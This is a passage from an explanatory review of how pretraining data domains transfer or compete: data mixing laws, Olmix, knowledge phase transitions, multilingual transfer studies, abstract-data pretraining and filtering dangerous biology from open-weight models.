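82.3%.

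## Transfer between languages, abstract data and other domains

A pretraining corpus may contain dozens of domains besides code and mathematics, and training a separate model to leave out each one in turn would take too much compute. Researchers can instead train many small models on different mixtures and fit a formula that predicts the loss on each domain from every domain's share of the mixture.

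### Data mixing laws

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this formula for the loss on domain $i$:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the training text, $c_i$ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and $k_i$ sets the scale. The coefficient $t_{ij}$ describes how training on domain $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$. Ye and colleagues interpret a negative coefficient as a sign that domain $j$ helps.

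The first experiments used two domains, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages, and models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The share of code ranged from 25% to 75%. After subtracting a constant from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of the remaining loss fell linearly as that domain's share rose. Later experiments added books as a third domain, fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and tested it on eight others. The average error for the loss on code was 0.04, while a guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses was off by 0.88.

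To see what the coefficients mean, suppose the fitted law for web text is

$$L_{\text{web}} = 2.5 + \exp(-0.2\,r_{\text{code}} - 0.6\,r_{\text{web}}).$$

More code makes the model worse at web text, even though both coefficients are negative, which seems to mean that code helps. The predicted loss rises from 3.11 with 25% code to 3.24 with 75% code because the code takes the place of web pages, which help three times as much.

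Even the sign is partly a matter of convention. The shares always add up to 1, so the same law can also be written as

$$L_{\text{web}} = 2.5 + 0.67\exp(0.2\,r_{\text{code}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{web}}).$$

This version gives the same prediction for every mixture, but the coefficient for code is now positive. Only the difference between two coefficients has a fixed meaning. It estimates the effect of replacing one domain with another, which the fixed-budget experiments on code also measured.

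Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad domains of the Pile, an open collection of English text and code. Most pairs of different domains had coefficients close to zero, so the loss on a domain depended mainly on how much data from that domain the model was trained on. But dialogue helped with internet text, and symbolic data made models worse at prose. Ye and colleagues also used the law to choose a mixture for training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The model needed 73% as many training steps to match the performance of one trained on the dataset's default mixture.

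The law applies to only one model size and one number of training tokens, so Ye and colleagues had to combine it with separate formulas for scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) instead puts model size, token count and shares into one formula. The law also assumes that the shares stay the same throughout training, so a single fit can't describe a run with mid-training. In *Aioli*, Chen found that existing mixing methods set such coefficients inaccurately. Chen's method re-estimates them during training to adjust the shares.

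A lower loss on a domain also doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular task, so some later work checks benchmarks as well. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 55 billion parameters, mixtures chosen with a law that takes model size into account gave higher benchmark accuracy than those chosen by other methods.

### Mixing for tasks

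Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind the data mixture of Olmo 3. It applies the same kind of law to tasks instead of domains:

1. Train many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures, using at least three more runs than three times the number of domains. For 64 domains, that is 195 runs.
2. For each of 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, fit a law that predicts the loss on the correct answer from the shares.
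3. Find the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, without repeating any domain more than four times or moving too far from the domains' natural proportions.

The small models were a fairly good guide to larger ones. Chen and colleagues trained models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures, and the mixtures' rankings at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.90. For models with 1 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73.

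A model with 1 billion parameters needed about 20,000 steps on the best mixture to reach the score that took 61,000 steps with the natural proportions. The gain is large, but the baseline is weak because it weights each domain by size, regardless of usefulness. The score is also the answer loss that the method is designed to minimise, so the result doesn't show that the model's written answers would improve as much.

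*Olmix* is more informative about how domains substitute for each other. Researchers often add a dataset during development and want to keep the relative shares of the old ones. Keeping them works well unless the new data affect the same tasks as the old data. When Chen and colleagues added a collection of code, they also had to recalculate the share of web pages about software development. Even when two domains are both useful for a task, including one can reduce the need for the other.

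A domain's share in the best mixture is a poor measure of its value. When Chen and colleagues allowed text to be repeated more often, the best mixture contained more software development and less literature. Literature had apparently received some of its share only because the more useful text had run out.

### When a small share teaches nothing

Mixing laws assume that loss changes smoothly with each domain's share of the data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a case where learning starts abruptly. They mixed educational web pages with biographies of invented people, much like those in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, and tested whether the model could fill in facts such as a birthplace.

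A model with 410 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 1.28 million people. When biographies made up 30% of the text or less, the model learned almost none of the facts in them, but at 40% its accuracy was 80%. Below this threshold, longer training barely helped. With 20% biographies, a model with 70 million parameters still had an accuracy near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

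Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for capacity, the amount of information a model can store. A well-trained model should use its capacity where it lowers the loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$. The benefit of a little more capacity for web text is then proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and a fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to beat that. The minimum frequency is therefore

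$$f_{\min} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

All the biographies are equally common, so they cross this threshold together. Below it, the model learns almost none of them, even if it has the capacity to store them all.

In a separate experiment with 10,000 people who appeared in the training data at unequal frequencies, the measured exponent was 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted from the loss on web text. An exponent of 1.15 means that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

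The theory also suggests that leaving out some of the biographies should help, because each remaining one appears more often if the biographies' total share stays the same. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-parameter model. When they kept 56% of the biographies, the model learned about 40% of all the facts instead of almost none. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still nearly zero.

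Transfer was almost impossible in these experiments, because web text can't help a model guess where an invented person was born. Real domains contain facts that vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so the overall change should be more gradual there. Still, Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to random facts.

### Languages

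Text in another language also competes for capacity, but it has much in common with the first language. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding such text helps or hurts by training over 10,000 small models on 252 languages. Each model was trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of a target language, plus up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages that were either similar to the target or dissimilar.

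They didn't remove any target-language text to make room, so a loss can't come from having less of it. They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that would give a model trained on that language alone the same loss. In their "small" models, adding 1 billion tokens from similar languages had these effects:

| Text in the target language | Adding the other languages was like |
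|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | having 22% more target text |
| 1 billion tokens | having 63% less target text |

Adding text in other languages helped the languages with the least text, at most as much as adding 33% more of their own text would. It hurt the languages with the most text, sometimes as much as removing over 85% of their text would. Languages with similar grammar helped most, and shared vocabulary made little further difference.

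The gain is useful for a language with little text, but each foreign token added very little. In the first row of the table, 1 billion foreign tokens helped as much as 220,000 target-language tokens, so a foreign token was worth about 1/4,500 of a target-language token. The small size of the multilingual models probably explains much of the losses in the second row, since even the largest had only 45 million parameters.

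Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters in 774 training runs. To measure transfer between two languages, they trained a model on equal amounts of both and compared it with a model trained only on the target language. If the second model reaches some loss after $d$ tokens and the bilingual model needs $\sigma$ tokens to reach it, the transfer score is

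$$\text{score} = 2 - \frac{\sigma}{d}.$$

| Score | Tokens the bilingual model needs | Of these, in the target language | The other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | $0.5\,d$ | Helps as much as the target language itself |
| 0 | $2d$ | $d$ | Neither helps nor harms |
| −0.5 | $2.5\,d$ | $1.25\,d$ | Interferes |

Longpre and colleagues used $d$ = 42 billion tokens and models with 2 billion parameters. Their full table covers 38 languages, or 1,444 pairs, but they measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The estimates explained 85% of the variation, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the score of any one pair.

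Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and the effects were mostly similar in both directions. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Hebrew was in the top five for 11 of the 30, so similarity between languages can't be the whole explanation.

Most language pairs did not help each other overall. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues rescaled the scores before plotting them, so these averages may not translate exactly into tokens. If they do, the bilingual models needed more target-language text than the single-language models, about 12% more when the scripts matched and 20% more when they differed. Pairs that share a script clearly transfer better, but usually this means that they interfere with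 each other less.

*ATLAS* also contains a scaling law that treats text in other languages as a substitute for text in the target language. Leaving out its correction for repeated text, the effective amount of data is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{target}} + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}.$$

The weight $\tau_i$ is the value of a token of language $i$ relative to a token of the target language, like the value of a code token in the earlier mathematics example. When all other languages shared one weight, the law explained 66% of the variation between mixtures it hadn't been fitted to. Separate weights for the three most common companion languages raised this to 82%. The choice of which languages to add therefore matters, as well as the number of tokens.

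Adding more languages increased the loss on each language, but the increase was smaller in larger models. This is consistent with the severe degradation Chang and colleagues found in their tiny models, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Chang and colleagues added ten languages at once.

### Abstract data before text

Two languages share grammar, names and facts about the world. Some researchers have removed nearly all such overlap by training models on abstract symbols before any text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example is the set of correctly nested bracket strings, such as "([]{})". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to keep track of the most recent bracket still open. Similar tracking is useful in English, where a verb may have to agree with a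 subject several phrases earlier.

*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) cites a finding that a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the final loss of a comparison model if it had first trained on formal languages. The paper's own study automates the design of the abstract data. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 writes a program that generates strings of symbols by rules such as nesting, copying, sorting and tracking a changing state. A tiny transformer trains on the output and then on a small set of real documents or puzzles. Claude then rewrites the program, and the search keeps the new version if the transformer does at least as well as before. After ten rounds, the best program generates pretraining data for a new transformer.

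Gu and colleagues tuned programs for four collections of text, two of them Python code, and for four puzzles. They then trained models on the data from the puzzle programs and fine-tuned them on the text. The table shows perplexity on unseen text, so lower is better.

| Data before the text | Wikipedia articles | Children's stories | CodeParrot (Python) | CodeSearchNet (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
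| Tuned on the same text collection | 5.28 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.98 |
| Tuned on Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 5.26 | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.98 |
| Tuned on Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 5.27 | 2.78 | 3.20 | 4.01 |
| Tuned on the 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 5.43 | 2.87 | 3.25 | 4.41 |
| Tuned on Countdown (arithmetic) | 5.39 | 2.86 | 3.25 | 4.55 |
| Hand-written program | 5.46 | 2.87 | 3.30 | 4.67 |
| None | 5.59 | 2.94 | 3.21 | 5.68 |

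The programs tuned on Blocksworld and Sokoban worked as well for text as the programs tuned on text. The other two seem to have transferred less well, but with three runs per cell, the difference isn't statistically significant. More than half of the difference comes from CodeSearchNet, where results varied most.

Since the strings contain no English words, the models can't have learned facts about the world from them. They could have learned general operations, such as finding an earlier symbol, copying it or matching the two ends of a nested structure. Induction heads perform one such operation, and they work on random tokens as well as on words. The makeup of the programs' data is consistent with this explanation. Between 43% and 74% of the data from the tuned programs came from the general rules of the hand-written program, and the two puzzle programs that transferred best had the least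 puzzle-specific data. The models also read text one byte at a time, so some of what carried over may have been learning about individual letters, digits and brackets.

Extra training steps alone don't explain the benefit, as they might if any training moved the random starting weights to a better place from which to learn. Gu and colleagues tested this by training every model for the same 60,000 steps on its abstract data. Data from previously published generators gave worse results than no abstract data on three of the four text collections, and data from the hand-written program did worse than none on CodeParrot.

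Gu and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld search without showing the AI model any Blocksworld problems. Models trained on the resulting programs solved 19.6% of the problems, compared with 21.6% when the AI model could see the task. This suggests that the search didn't need knowledge of the puzzle, but the evidence is weak. Results varied so much between runs, from no problems solved to many, that nine runs could easily have missed a substantial difference.

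The controls show that the kind of data matters, but the benefit may still be mainly a faster start. Averaged over the four collections, the lead over models without abstract data shrank from 1.69 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning to 0.31 after 20,000. A further control could shuffle the pretrained weights within each layer, which would keep their overall size but destroy whatever operations they perform. If the shuffled weights helped as much, the benefit wouldn't depend on the models having learned any operations.

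Training on abstract data first also used more computing power than it saved. It took 60,000 steps on symbols and saved the equivalent of about 2,000 steps on text, measured at the standard 10,000 text steps. This could still be worthwhile when text is scarce. The models were extremely small, with 0.15 to 3.36 million parameters, and the lead after 10,000 steps was smaller in the larger ones.

### Removing dangerous biology

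Developers sometimes want to prevent transfer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. They then tested the models with proxy questions about related knowledge rather than actual weapons.

Broadly, the models did not recover the missing knowledge from the remaining biology and other science, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also much harder to restore by later fine-tuning on the removed subject than in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pretraining. A filtered model can still use such information if it is in the prompt.

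This seems to conflict with *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, where other training made up for part of the data withheld for a skill. The results probably differ because other text can replace some kinds of missing data better than others. A model can practise careful reading or logical inference on almost any text, but a specialised laboratory fact may appear in only a few documents and be very hard to work out from the others. LittleLearner failed at eighth-grade mathematics when it was trained without any examples of it, which fits this explanation.

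The experiment doesn't show that filtering would work as well for much more capable models. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers still need to measure how the effect of filtering changes with scale. A stronger model might use related subjects to infer more of what was removed, especially if the missing ability involves reasoning rather than facts.

### Shared basics and competing specialities

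Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why domains both help each other and compete. They extend the quantization model to several domains, each with its own list of skills from common to rare. The domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar and simple logic, but not the rare ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills in total. If it learns the first $x_i$ skills of domain $i$, the loss left on that domain is

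$$c_i\, x_i^{-b_i},$$

where $c_i$ and $b_i$ are constants. The model divides its capacity so as to minimise the average of these losses, weighted by the domains' shares.

Suppose a model has room for 900 skills, $c_i$ is 100 and $b_i$ is 1. It trains on a large language with 80% of the text and a small one with 20%. The best division gives the large language twice as many skills as the small one.

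| Training text | Skills in the large language | Skills in the small language | Loss left on the large language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language only | 900 | | 0.111 |
| Both, with no skills in common | 600 | 300 | 0.167 |
| Both, with 300 skills in common | 800 | 400 | 0.125 |

The shared skills take up space only once, which removes most of the penalty. In a model with room for 9,000 skills, the penalty to the large language from adding the small one would be only 0.006 without overlap and 0.005 with it. Competition therefore matters less in a larger model, but overlap also helps less, because most of what a large model learns is specialised.

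This fits the smaller penalty for extra languages in large models, although the penalty in the example shrinks partly because a large model has little removable loss left. With no overlap between the languages, adding the second raises the removable loss by half at both model sizes. *ATLAS* measures the change in total loss, much of which no model can remove, so its results don't show that larger models lose a smaller share of what they could have learned.

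When a language has little text, the model is limited by the number of examples, so text in a related language helps by supplying more examples of the shared skills. Capacity alone can't explain this gain. Once a language has enough text of its own, the model has already learned those skills, and text in the related language mainly adds specialised material that competes for the model's capacity. Whether one domain helps another may therefore depend on how much of the second domain the model has already read, as well as on how similar the two are.

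Dai and Zheng's formulas fitted measured losses better than earlier mixing laws did, with fewer adjustable numbers. Their theory assumes that the shared skills are grammar and logic, but they didn't measure this, and the good fit doesn't prove it. The theory also assumes that rare skills never overlap, which is a simplification, but in tests on artificial data its predictions stayed accurate even when 40% of the rare skills were shared.

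If the effects change with model size, small test models can mislead developers. The 30-million-parameter models in *Olmix* ranked mixtures of broad domains well, probably because even a small model learns something from each domain. Using small models to judge a small collection of specialised facts is riskier, because they may learn none of the facts and show no benefit, while a large model trained on the same mixture could learn most of them.
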